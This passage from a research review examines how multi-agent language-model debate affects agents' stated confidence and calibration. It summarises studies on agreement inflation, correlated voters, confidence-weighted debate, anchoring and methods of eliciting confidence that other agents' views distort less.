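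Agreement overstated accuracy in every row, and by more after debate than after working alone. Under noise, the excess ranged from about 0 to 18 points and was smaller than after debate in all six cases. Extra text explains this result less easily than it explains the narrower right–wrong gap. In these small models, reading peers most clearly damaged agreement as a sign of accuracy, since the models' stated scores were already nearly useless.

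A preliminary test with Qwen 2.5 32B on GSM-Hard suggests that the problem isn't limited to the smallest models. When the agents worked alone, an average of 79.3% of them agreed, and their vote was right 63.0% of the time. After debate, an average of 96.5% agreed, but the vote was right 58.6% of the time.

### Confidence in debates that end wrong

In the teams of identical agents, most scores started at 100, so they could not rise. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that scores moved more in a much more varied set of debates, reported in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Their teams usually had three, five or seven agents, drawn from open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. The questions covered subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming. Most non-programming debates ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the agents agreed.

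The table compares average stated confidence in debates that ended with a right answer and those that ended with a wrong one. The first row is the final level minus the reported rise.

| | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first round | 87.6% | 78.9% |
| Confidence in the final round | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Rise from first to final round | 5.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Rise after an agent changed its answer | 10.6 points | 7.4 points |

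Pitre and colleagues conclude that debate can make agents more committed to an answer even when it is wrong, and they advise against using stated confidence to decide which agent to trust or when to stop the debate. The advice is reasonable, since just over half of their 7,300 runs ended with the correct answer, while stated confidence averaged around 90%.

Confidence rose more in debates that ended in a wrong answer, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because those debates began with lower confidence and had more room to rise. Their confidence rose by about 50% of the distance to 100, compared with about 45% in debates that ended in the right answer. A process that moved every agent roughly halfway to certainty, whether its answer was right or wrong, would produce nearly the same table. That would still be a failure to discriminate between right and wrong answers, because the confidence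 gap between the two groups of debates shrank from 8.7 points to 3.8.

Pitre and colleagues did not test agents reconsidering without peers, so their results do not establish how much of the rise in confidence came from debate. Agents might have become more confident after several attempts on their own. Debates also stopped once the agents agreed, so even a perfectly calibrated agent would often be more confident in the final round than at the start. Agents saw one another's scores, as they did in Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams, and a high score from one agent may have raised the others'.

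The last row of the table is more encouraging. Agents that changed their answers became more confident in both groups, but their confidence rose more when the debate ended in the right answer. Some of that increase may have reflected a real correction.

Pitre and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the debates ended after the first round, because the agents had agreed before reading one another's answers. These debates reached the right answer about 82% of the time, compared with 46% for longer debates. Easy questions probably explain much of the difference, since agents that know the answer will agree immediately. Even so, knowing when the agents agreed would help a user judge how much to trust their answer.

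### Confidence after being persuaded

*CRAwDAD* is a more favorable case for debate because it paired two different reasoning models and the discussion made both more accurate. Qwen3 32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 discussed 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, with at most two turns each. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek's from 78.0% to 87.5%, so some increase in average confidence was justified.

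The rise in a model's confidence after it was persuaded is harder to justify, because the model's own first answer is still evidence against the answer it has just adopted. Suppose the two models had answered independently and disagreed, and DeepSeek then switched to Qwen3's answer. Using their initial accuracies, the odds in favor of that answer are

$$\frac{0.842/0.158}{0.780/0.220} \approx \frac{5.3}{3.5} \approx 1.5$$

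or a probability of about 60%. If the models had agreed from the start, multiplying the same two odds instead of dividing them would give about 95%. A model that goes from disagreement to 95% confidence has treated its opponent's opinion as support and forgotten its own earlier opinion.

The 60% figure applies to a model that learns only its opponent's answer. CRAwDAD's models also exchanged arguments, and a model can check for itself whether a calculation is right or a causal assumption is mistaken. A sound argument could justify confidence well above 60%, and debate changed wrong answers to right ones far more often than the reverse. Determining whether the rise in confidence was excessive would require comparing the models' confidence after persuasion with the accuracy of the answers they were persuaded to give.

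The experiment's design limits what the rise can show. The prompts told the models to be confident, and their stated confidence never fell below 60% and was similar for right and wrong answers. Vamosi and Forkert also didn't test models reconsidering their answers alone. Models gave in more often to more confident opponents, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the confidence number itself was persuasive or whether confident opponents had better arguments.

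### What happens to token probabilities

A model's stated confidence might rise during a debate without a similar change in its token probabilities. *The Confident Liar* measured these probabilities in debates about essay scores, in which one GPT-4o-mini agent argued for a score and another criticized its reasoning. The probabilities indicated serious failures, such as invented evidence, more accurately for the first agent (AUROC 0.80) than for the critic (0.63).

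Those AUROC values are probably optimistic, because each comes from the best of many ways of summarizing the probabilities. The experiment also has no before-and-after comparison. Neither agent revised an answer or tried to reach agreement, and a third agent chose the final score. The results show that the usefulness of token-level confidence can depend on an agent's role, but they don't show whether consensus raises it.

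In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a peer's message more directly. They ran debates among three copies of the same model (Qwen3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 E4B), using 2,400 questions about facts, morals and safety. In the control, which they call reflection, the same agents went through the same number of rounds without seeing one another's messages. To measure how far a message moved an agent, they compared the probability of the peer's option with that of the agent's own previous option.

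On average, messages from disagreeing peers raised the log odds of the peer's answer by 1.95 in Qwen and 5.23 in Gemma, which multiplies the odds by about 7 and 190. On a two-option question, an independent peer that is right 88% of the time would justify a factor of 7, but only one that is almost never wrong would justify a factor of 190. These factors may overstate how much the agents changed their minds, because raw token probabilities are often too extreme. The peers also gave arguments, which could justify a larger change than their answers alone. But the peers were copies of the agent they influenced, which is a reason for the agent to change its mind less than it should for an equally accurate outsider.

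Token probabilities also depended on whether a message was labeled as the agent's own or a peer's. When the researchers swapped the labels so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own previous response, the odds of the answer in that text rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the text within the prompt had little effect. The latitude experiment had found a similar preference for a model's own answer.

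In another test, Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer right after reading their peers' messages. Among the agents that changed their answers in the debate, 49% to 65% already gave their eventual answer at this point, compared with 13% to 35% of those that changed their answers during reflection. Many agents had therefore settled on a new answer before they wrote their reasons for it, and someone reading the transcript could easily mistake those reasons for an independent derivation of the same conclusion.

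### What a unanimous answer is worth

When the first answers of Batra and colleagues' agents split two to one, debate led to unanimity 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as reflection did. The group settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of these cases. Pitre and colleagues' varied teams also tended to keep the majority's answer. When the initial majority was wrong, the final answer was wrong about two thirds of the time.

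Debate improved accuracy over a simple vote on the first answers by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for Llama. Unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than after reflection in all three models, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 7.4 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma.

Part of this increase follows from the higher rate of agreement. A group that agrees more often will also agree on more wrong answers, even if each unanimous answer is as reliable as before. The increase still makes disagreement less useful for finding errors. After debate, Qwen's majority answer was wrong on 10.8% of the questions, and all three agents agreed on a wrong answer on 9.8%. A user who checked only the answers on which the agents disagreed would therefore miss about nine in ten errors. Under reflection, the agents agreed on a wrong answer on 6.6% of the questions. Qwen's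 accuracy was not clearly different there, so the same user would miss roughly six in ten errors.

How much confidence a unanimous answer deserves depends on how independently the agents reached it. Take three agents, each right 70% of the time on questions with two options. If they are independent and all choose the same option, the probability that it is right is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} = \frac{0.343}{0.343 + 0.027} \approx 0.93$$

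If two of the agents copied the third, the probability stays at 70%.

Batra and colleagues use an *effective number of independent voters* to describe cases between these extremes. It starts from the correlation $\rho$ in correctness between agents answering the same question. Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $v$ be the variance of one score. The average of $n$ equally correlated scores then has variance

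$$\frac{v}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

whereas the average of $m$ independent scores has variance $v/m$. The effective number is the $m$ that makes these equal:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{3}{1+2\rho} \text{ for three agents}$$

With $\rho = 0$, three agents count as three voters, and with $\rho = 1$ they count as one.

Converting the effective number into a confidence level requires knowing how the agents came to be correlated. One simple possibility is that all three share a single opinion with probability $\rho$ and otherwise judge independently. If each agent is still 70% accurate, agreement justifies the following levels of confidence.

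| Correlation in correctness | Effective number of voters | Justified confidence when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 93% |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 71% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 70% |

Batra and colleagues ran a longer experiment, with twelve rounds, and looked at questions on which the agents had initially disagreed. Three debating agents ended up counting as only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, while reflecting agents counted as 1.70 to 2.10. By the formula, these correspond to correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 after reflection. In the table's example, switching from reflection to debate would lower the justified confidence from about 80% to 70%, even though the agents agree more often.

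Copying is only one reason for a low effective number. Agents also succeed and fail together because some questions are easier than others and because copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge. When Batra and colleagues included every question with a reference answer, three agents counted as only 1.27 to 1.62 voters after three rounds of reflection, and as 1.07 after three rounds of debate. Even during reflection, when they didn't communicate, three copies of a model were never close to three independent opinions. Comparing debate with reflection isolates the effect of debate.

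Bertalanič and Fortuna's results show how a loss of independence can hurt a group even as its members improve. On GSM-Hard, 54.0% of Qwen's individual answers were right when the agents worked alone, and voting raised this to 61.0%. After debate, 56.1% of the individual answers were right, but voting raised this only to 58.8%. Llama showed the same pattern, although the drop in its voting accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Voting corrects errors when agents make different mistakes, and debate had made their mistakes more alike.

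Batra and colleagues didn't ask for stated confidence, so their experiment can't show whether agents allow for this dependence. The calculation shows how overconfident they could become if they don't. Suppose the three independent agents at 70% all give the same answer in round one. After reading one another's answers, each should be 93% confident. In the next round, each sees two peers who are also 93% confident. If it treats their updated views as independent evidence, it cubes its odds of about 12.7 to 1 and reaches 99.95% confidence. But the group has gained no evidence since the first exchange, so its confidence should have stayed at 93%.

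## Agents that see one another's confidence scores

In some of these debates, agents read one another's confidence scores along with the answers, but the researchers didn't compare debates with and without the scores. Bayes' rule suggests why sharing them could help. An agent's accuracy is an average over many questions, whereas a good confidence score applies to the question at hand. Suppose the model that is 70% sure the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 25.3 reads an answer of 16.8 from an independent, calibrated peer. If the peer is 90% confident, the model should switch and be 79% sure of 16.8. If the peer is only 55% confident, the model should keep 25.3 and be about 66% sure. Without scores, it would have to treat both answers alike.

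### ConfMAD

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, built ConfMAD, a debate system in which agents see one another's confidence scores. They had noticed that when only one of two debating models (GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4) started with the right answer, fewer than half of the debates ended in agreement on it.

In ConfMAD, two models first answer alone, giving reasons and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score is based on either the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities or a number the model states. A calibration step corrects the score before the other model sees it. In two more rounds, the models speak in turn and read everything said so far, including the scores. They are prompted to pay special attention to the scores and to examine low-confidence answers further. The system's final answer is that of the more confident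 model, with ties broken at random.

Lin and Hooi tried three ways of correcting the scores. Platt scaling, which the earlier studies also used, fits a curve to the raw scores. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of past answers that had similar scores. Temperature scaling, which works only for token-level confidence, makes the token probabilities less extreme. They fitted each correction on separate questions that the models had answered alone.

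The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini paired with Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. The benchmarks are BIGGSM (long arithmetic problems), BBH (mixed reasoning tasks), MMLU (academic questions) and MATH (competition problems).

| Partner and questions | No scores | Token-level, raw | Token-level, Platt | Stated, raw | Stated, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BIGGSM | 62.1% | 62.7% | 63.2% | 60.8% | 65.5% |
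| Llama, BBH | 73.0% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama, MMLU | 78.3% | 80.4% | 83.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| Llama, MATH | 69.3% | 71.9% | 71.1% | 73.0% | 72.5% |
| Phi-4, BIGGSM | 69.3% | 69.4% | 74.7% | 70.8% | 73.0% |
| Phi-4, BBH | 73.8% | 77.8% | 77.7% | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| Phi-4, MMLU | 80.5% | 80.1% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| Phi-4, MATH | 75.5% | 78.4% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Average | 72.7% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 75.1% | 76.3% |

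Debates with raw scores were about two points more accurate on average than debates without scores, and Platt scaling added another one or two points. However, raw scores did better than Platt-scaled ones in three of the sixteen comparisons and equally well in another. Histogram binning was unreliable. When it was applied to stated confidence on BIGGSM, the accuracy of the pair with Phi-4 fell to 67.5%, below the result without scores.

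Part of the gain comes from the rule for choosing the final answer, because without scores a coin toss settles disagreements between the two models. This part seems small. On MMLU with Llama, the average accuracy of the two models in the last round rose from 78.3% without scores to 82.4% with Platt-scaled token-level scores. Choosing the more confident model's answer added only 0.9 points.

### Did the right agent have the higher score?

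Lin and Hooi also counted how often the correct model had the higher score when only one model was correct and the scores differed. The table gives some of their results for GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4.

| Questions and score | First answers | After one round of debate | Final accuracy | Accuracy without scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, token-level, raw | 61% | 27% | 80.1% | 80.5% |
| MMLU, token-level, Platt | 67% | 57% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
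| BBH, stated, raw | 41% | 45% | 76.0% | 73.8% |
| BBH, stated, Platt | 58% | 49% | 78.1% | 73.8% |
| MATH, stated, raw | 42% | 51% | 78.4% | 75.5% |
| MATH, stated, Platt | 77% | 73% | 78.4% | 75.5% |

The MMLU results support sharing scores, since accuracy improved only when the scores usually favored the right model. The BBH and MATH results are harder to reconcile with this, because accuracy rose by two to three points even though raw stated scores favored the wrong model more often than the right one in the first round. Lin and Hooi attribute the MATH result to frequent ties. Alternatively, the instruction to further examine doubtful answers may have improved the models' work regardless of the scores. Debates with shuffled scores would test this, but Lin and Hooi's comparisons don't include any.

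Platt scaling never changes the order of one model's own scores, but it can change which model has the higher score because each model has its own curve. If both models report 100, the curves might convert one score to 76 and the other to 82, based on how often each model is right when it reports 100. The corrected scores then show which model is generally better on such questions, but not which one knows this particular answer. This may have happened often, since MMLU had 212 first-round disagreements with unequal scores before Platt scaling and 394 after it.

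The correction also held up less well for stated confidence. On the questions used to fit the curves, the expected calibration error after Platt scaling averaged 3.2 points for token-level confidence and 4.3 for stated confidence. For the final answers of the debates, it averaged 3.0 and 9.5. The error rose only for stated confidence, even though two reasons to expect some increase apply equally to both measures. The questions were new, and picking the more confident of two models tends to select inflated scores. A curve fitted to the confidence models state when they answer alone may therefore not fit the confidence they state after a debate.

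In a more controlled test, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) had teams of three models debate logic puzzles about who is lying, and varied one feature of the debate at a time. The paper concluded that letting agents see one another's self-reported confidence brought limited gains, and that the models' reasoning ability and the team's diversity mattered most.

### Why weighting by confidence might help

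ConfMAD lets the models decide how to use a confidence score. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of how models should use it and train them to do so. They start from a result by Choi and colleagues about debates among copies of one model, in which an agent's belief works like a tally of votes for each option. The agent adds one vote for every answer it hears, then chooses its next answer with probability proportional to each option's votes.

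If the agent's tally has total weight $S$ and gives the right option a share $p$, and the answers it hears have total weight $W$, of which a share $q$ falls on the right option, its new belief in the right option is

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{S\,p + W\,q}{S + W}$$

Suppose $S = 10$ and $p = 60\%$. The agent hears five answers from agents like itself, each right with probability 60%. On average three are right, so the expected new belief is $(6+3)/(10+5)$, which is still 60%. A single debate can raise or lower the belief, but the expected change is zero. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

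Zhu and colleagues weight each vote by the speaker's confidence instead of counting it as 1. The table continues the example, with three right answers and two wrong ones.

| Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Share of weight on the right option | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 71% | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 48% | 57% |

In the first row, the belief drifts towards the right answer, and repeating the process over several rounds should increase the gain. This result assumes that confidence is positively correlated with correctness, meaning that each agent's right answers receive at least as much confidence on average as its answers overall, and sometimes more. The assumption has to hold in every round, including the later ones, when the agents' confidence already reflects what they have read.

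The theory simplifies how language models behave. It predicts that plain debate neither helps nor harms on average, but debate lowered accuracy in a test on school mathematics problems. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 90.8% of the problems alone, while five copies solved only 84.7% after debating for five rounds and voting. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that counting votes leaves out effects such as the order of the messages and a model's own further reasoning.

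To make the assumption more realistic, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to report better scores. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers converted to a number $w$ between 0 and 1. The reward was proportional to

$$z \log w + (1-z)\log(1-w)$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model maximizes this reward on average by reporting its true probability of being right. On hard questions, this first stage of training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama. In a second stage, the models read other agents' answers and scores, and the reward also depended on whether the revised answer was right.

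Averaged over six question sets, debates among the trained models were more accurate than plain debates by 5.2 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Llama, and more accurate than a simple majority vote by 1.3 and 2.5 points. Training alone could produce some of these gains, so Zhu and colleagues also trained models to pick the best answer without rewarding confidence. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of first answers, the version rewarded for confidence was more accurate by 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. This is the fairest estimate of what the scores contributed, and it is much smaller than the gain over plain debate.

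### When the scores carry little information

In the simplest failure, shown in the middle row of the table, every agent reports the maximum, so the weights are equal and the debate works like a plain one. Raw scores can come close to this, as they did in the teams of ten identical agents. Zhu and colleagues had the same problem in training. On easy questions, many of the model's attempts were right and had a confidence of 10, so the rewards hardly differed and the model struggled to learn. They had to switch to questions that the model got right about half the time.

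Confidence scores that do vary can still be poor guides to correctness. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studied groups of similar agents that judge whether text is supported by its sources. After a second round, confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence but at only 0.10 with correctness. Answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, compared with about 58% for those at 0.9 or above, so an agent that gave the most weight to its most confident peers would have favored slightly less accurate answers. Before debate, the scores were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.535), and they improved afterward (0.606).

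Even well-calibrated scores can lead to overconfidence if an agent counts shared evidence twice. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) combined two debating models' scores into a system-wide score in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*. One method multiplies the models' odds, which treats them as independent. If two models agree and each has odds of 4 to 1 (80%), the combined odds are 16 to 1 (94%). Across 30 combinations of model pair and question set, this method was overconfident because the two models' scores were correlated. The researchers corrected this by raising the combined odds to a power $w$ of at most 1, fitted on separate questions. With $w = 0.5$, 16 to 1 becomes 4 to 1, so the second model's agreement adds nothing. The correction improved calibration without changing which answers ranked as most certain.

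Elahi and colleagues did this calculation outside the models. An agent in a debate has to make the same adjustment itself when it reads a peer's score, and neither ConfMAD's prompt nor the vote-counting theory includes a method for this.

### Numbers as anchors

A peer's score might also influence a model just by being a number. In *anchoring*, an estimate moves towards a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists measure it by giving one group a high anchor and another a low one, then comparing their median estimates:

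$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}$$

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. The index is typically about 0.49 for people.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on general-knowledge quantities and on quantities involving invented commodities. The median index was 0.00 for the known quantities and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented ones, whether or not the prompt said the study was about anchoring. The model ignored the number when it knew the answer and copied it almost exactly when it didn't. Bose points out that copying may be rational, because the prompt gave no other information about an invented quantity. The test did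 not cover partial knowledge, which is the most relevant case for confidence.

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing a number shifts a model's estimate. They used factual questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know, such as the number of fjords in Norway. In one test, they asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, then asked for an estimate. In another, they put an irrelevant sentence before the question, such as one about a slot machine stopping on 114. The share of questions showing a clear effect ranged from 22% to about 61% across 11 models. For GPT-4o, it was 37% with related numbers and 13% with irrelevant ones. The two reasoning models were the least affected overall, but related numbers still influenced about a third of their answers. A peer's confidence in the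 same answer is more like a related number than an irrelevant one.

Anchors affect token probabilities as well as written estimates. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave four small models nine numerical options and compared the effect of a slot-machine number with that of a string of X's of the same length. The number shifted probability towards nearby options in all four models. A high anchor moved the average estimate by 20% of the range of options in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 2% in that of Llama 3.1 8B. The paper also cites an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman, in which models with low confidence remained susceptible to anchors even when they were accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist them. If the same is true of shared scores, a peer's number would most influence unsure agents,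 including those that are right.

### Forecasters who see other forecasts

Very few experiments test whether seeing a peer's confidence anchors a model's own. When Dhayalkar showed models their peers' percentages, some updates moved away from the peer's number, which anchoring alone wouldn't cause. Prasad and Nguyen's debates with visible bets also leave the question open.

Forecasting suits this question because the answer is itself a probability. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave groups of three models 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model made a forecast alone, read the other two forecasts and the reasons for them, and could then revise its own. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others were three copies of one of these models. The researchers scored each group's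 median forecast by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better.

| Group | Background information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
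| Three copies | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The improvement in the first row is small, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. It would also just miss significance after a strict correction for four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. Still, it makes sense that different models would gain more from one another than copies of one model would. The calibration curves showed no consistent change in any of the four conditions, so reading other forecasts did not clearly make the models over- or underconfident.

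This experiment can't isolate anchoring, because the models saw the numbers and the reasons together, and no models revised their forecasts without seeing others' forecasts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini estimating probabilities over several rounds. It reports better calibration than Metaculus on a selected set of questions, but it doesn't separate the effect of seeing other estimates. The idea that agents anchor on one another's confidence is therefore an inference from experiments with other kinds of numbers. A direct test would show a model a randomly chosen confidence score from a peer, without any reasons, and measure how far the model's own confidence moves towards it.

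## Methods for eliciting confidence that other views distort less

Some methods change what a model is asked about its confidence, or when it is asked. Others compute a confidence level from the model's replies afterwards, which also works for groups of models that have influenced one another. Changing the question takes much less computation, but most tests of it don't expose the model to other agents' views.

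### Presenting the answer as the user's

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, tests how a small change of wording affects a model's confidence in an answer. The researchers placed each of the four options from multiple-choice questions in the conversation in turn, either as the model's own reply or inside the user's message, and measured the model's confidence in that option using P(True), a stated percentage and a seven-step verbal scale. The table gives averages for six open models.

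| Measure | Extra confidence in the model's "own" answer | Fall in calibration error when the answer is the user's | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 9.8 points | 0.088 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points | 0.195 |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 points | 26.1 points | 0.252 |

The paper's headline figure of 26% is therefore an average for the verbal scale, on which individual models varied widely. The extra confidence was 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 46.1 points for Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with 11.2 points of extra confidence on the percentage scale and 22.2 on the verbal scale.

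The design may overstate how well the remedy would work in use. Only one of the four options is right, so a calibrated model's confidence would average 25% across them and total 100%. The actual totals were 198% to 315% for the model's "own" answers and 135% to 243% for the user's, depending on the measure. Confidence was so far above accuracy that almost any method of lowering it would have reduced the calibration error. In use, a model rates only the answer it chose, and these models chose correctly 58% to 83% of the time, so there is less overconfidence to remove and an equally large cut could leave the model underconfident. On three sets of questions without lettered options, the remedy reduced calibration error by 6 to 18 points on average, depending on the questions and the measure.

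Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it isn't clear whether the change helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Their plots suggest it might, since models gave many wrong answers almost no confidence when the user supplied them, but up to 60% when the same answers appeared as the models' own.

### Does this invite deference to the user?

In BASIL, a user's opinion swayed all six models more than a stranger's did, so moving an answer into the user's message might replace ownership bias with deference to the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that deference would have raised confidence in the user's answers, whereas confidence fell. The fall shows that the ownership effect was larger than any deference, but it doesn't rule deference out. If relabeling an answer removed 30 points of ownership bias and added 5 points of deference, confidence would still fall by 25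 points.

The wording probably kept deference to the user low. The user's message presents "a multiple-choice question (with answer)" and asks how confident the model is that "the answer" is correct, so the user never claims to believe it. (The other version asks about "your answer", so the two prompts differ in more than the answer's position.) A user who wrote "I think it's 25.3" would be giving an opinion, which was enough to change the model's confidence in BASIL. Anyone using the remedy should therefore keep the wording impersonal.

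Telling the model that the answer came from another model might avoid both problems. When Kumaran and colleagues did this in the latitude experiment, the bias toward the first answer disappeared, but they measured token-level confidence, not a stated rating.

None of these changes removes what other people have said from the conversation. If it contains three messages in which others insist on 16.8, the model still sees them when it rates an answer labeled as the user's. Scoring the answer again in a fresh context, as Asad and colleagues did, removes them.

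### Asking for several estimates

People's judgments sometimes improve when they average several guesses of their own. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether models also benefit from this. The model gives one number in the direct format and five numbers, each with a weight, in the multi-estimate format, where a program then computes the weighted average.

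In one example, a model estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked directly. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5% (weight 0.15), 1% (0.30), 2% (0.30), 3% (0.15) and 5% (0.10), for a weighted average of 1.925%.

The main study tested six model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for several biases known from human psychology, such as anchoring, hindsight and neglect of base rates. Of the 45 tests Jhang specified in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect exceeded the threshold Jhang had set beforehand for an effect large enough to matter, and it was harmful. After reading that an event had happened, gpt-oss-120B should have given it a probability of 100%, but the multi-estimate format moved its answers further from 100%.

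Part of that harm may arise because no estimate can exceed 100%, so any spread among the five estimates lowers their average. The same would happen to a model that should be almost certain, for instance because several independent peers agree with it.

A follow-up experiment used probability problems with a known correct answer. Asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.75 points. Whether the program then used or ignored the weights changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the increase came from requesting the weights rather than from the averaging.

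When Jhang used a coarser answer scale, the models repeated percentages from the prompt less often but made larger errors. Having them work through the probability calculation in short steps brought the error close to its minimum. If a peer's accuracy is known, asking for this calculation may therefore work better than asking for more guesses, though Jhang's problems didn't involve peers.

### Recording confidence before exposure

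A model's confidence rating can't reflect other agents' views if the model gives it before reading them. Asking for the rating afterwards and telling the model to disregard what others said is not an adequate substitute. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested such instructions on 60 disputes between two people. Each prompt contained both sides' accounts and labeled one as the user's. They swapped the labels and measured how much this changed the odds that a model sided with a given account.

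Attributing an account to the user raised its log odds by an average of 16.1 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. Instructions to ignore the user's identity, or to answer as if it were unknown, left this bias above 11 in Qwen and between 2.5 and 6.6 in GPT-4.1. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favor the other party by 5.9.

A second experiment compared such instructions with actually withholding the information. The models made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without information about race and gender. Qwen's log odds with this information differed by an average of 1.3 from its log odds without it. When the prompt told Qwen to estimate what it would have said without the information, the gap grew to 5.5. For GPT-4.1, it grew from 3.9 to 9.2. Putting a redacted version of the case into the same conversation and asking the model to consider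 only that version didn't solve the problem either.

A fresh copy of the model that receives only the redacted case is blind to the information that was removed. Christian and Mazor gave such a copy's verdict to the original model. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 79% of the time, and did so more often when it favored the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). A program that needs the blind judgment should therefore use it directly rather than ask the exposed model to approve it.

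These results are a reason to doubt prompts that ask an agent to reason independently after showing it other agents' views. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) uses a debate prompt that tells each agent to work through the key steps again before reading its peers' responses. But those responses appear above the instruction, so the agent can't work as though it had never received them.

A rating from before exposure leaves out any evidence the other views provide. In the latitude example, the model should be 70% confident before the adviser disagrees and 37% confident afterwards. One solution is to store the 70% and have a program update it using Bayes' rule, which would avoid the excessive reaction to contrary advice that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma. This requires knowing how accurate and independent the adviser is, and it can't take the adviser's reasons into account.

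The model should also not see its stored rating if it is going to answer again. Seeing their own first answers made the models in the latitude experiment overconfident in them. But hiding first answers made three of the four models that Ni and Zou tested conform to their peers more often.

Elahi and colleagues come closest to directly comparing confidence before and after exposure. They had pairs of small open models answer questions, read each other's reasoning and answer again. One of their measures is the *area under the accuracy–rejection curve* (AUARC). They compute it by discarding the least confident answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of those that remain, so the score rises when more answers are correct and when the correct answers have higher confidence than the wrong ones. The table shows results for stated confidence, using the better model of each pair. The first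 two rows give the change from before debate to after it.

| | Yes-or-no reading questions | Stance detection (VAST) | Stance detection (EZStance) | Hate speech | College-level MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUARC, points | −1.5 | −2.2 | −5.1 | −8.4 | +8.4 |
| Accuracy (F1 score), points | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| Brier score | 0.149 → 0.169 | 0.212 → 0.212 | 0.231 → 0.228 | 0.241 → 0.246 | 0.237 → 0.214 |

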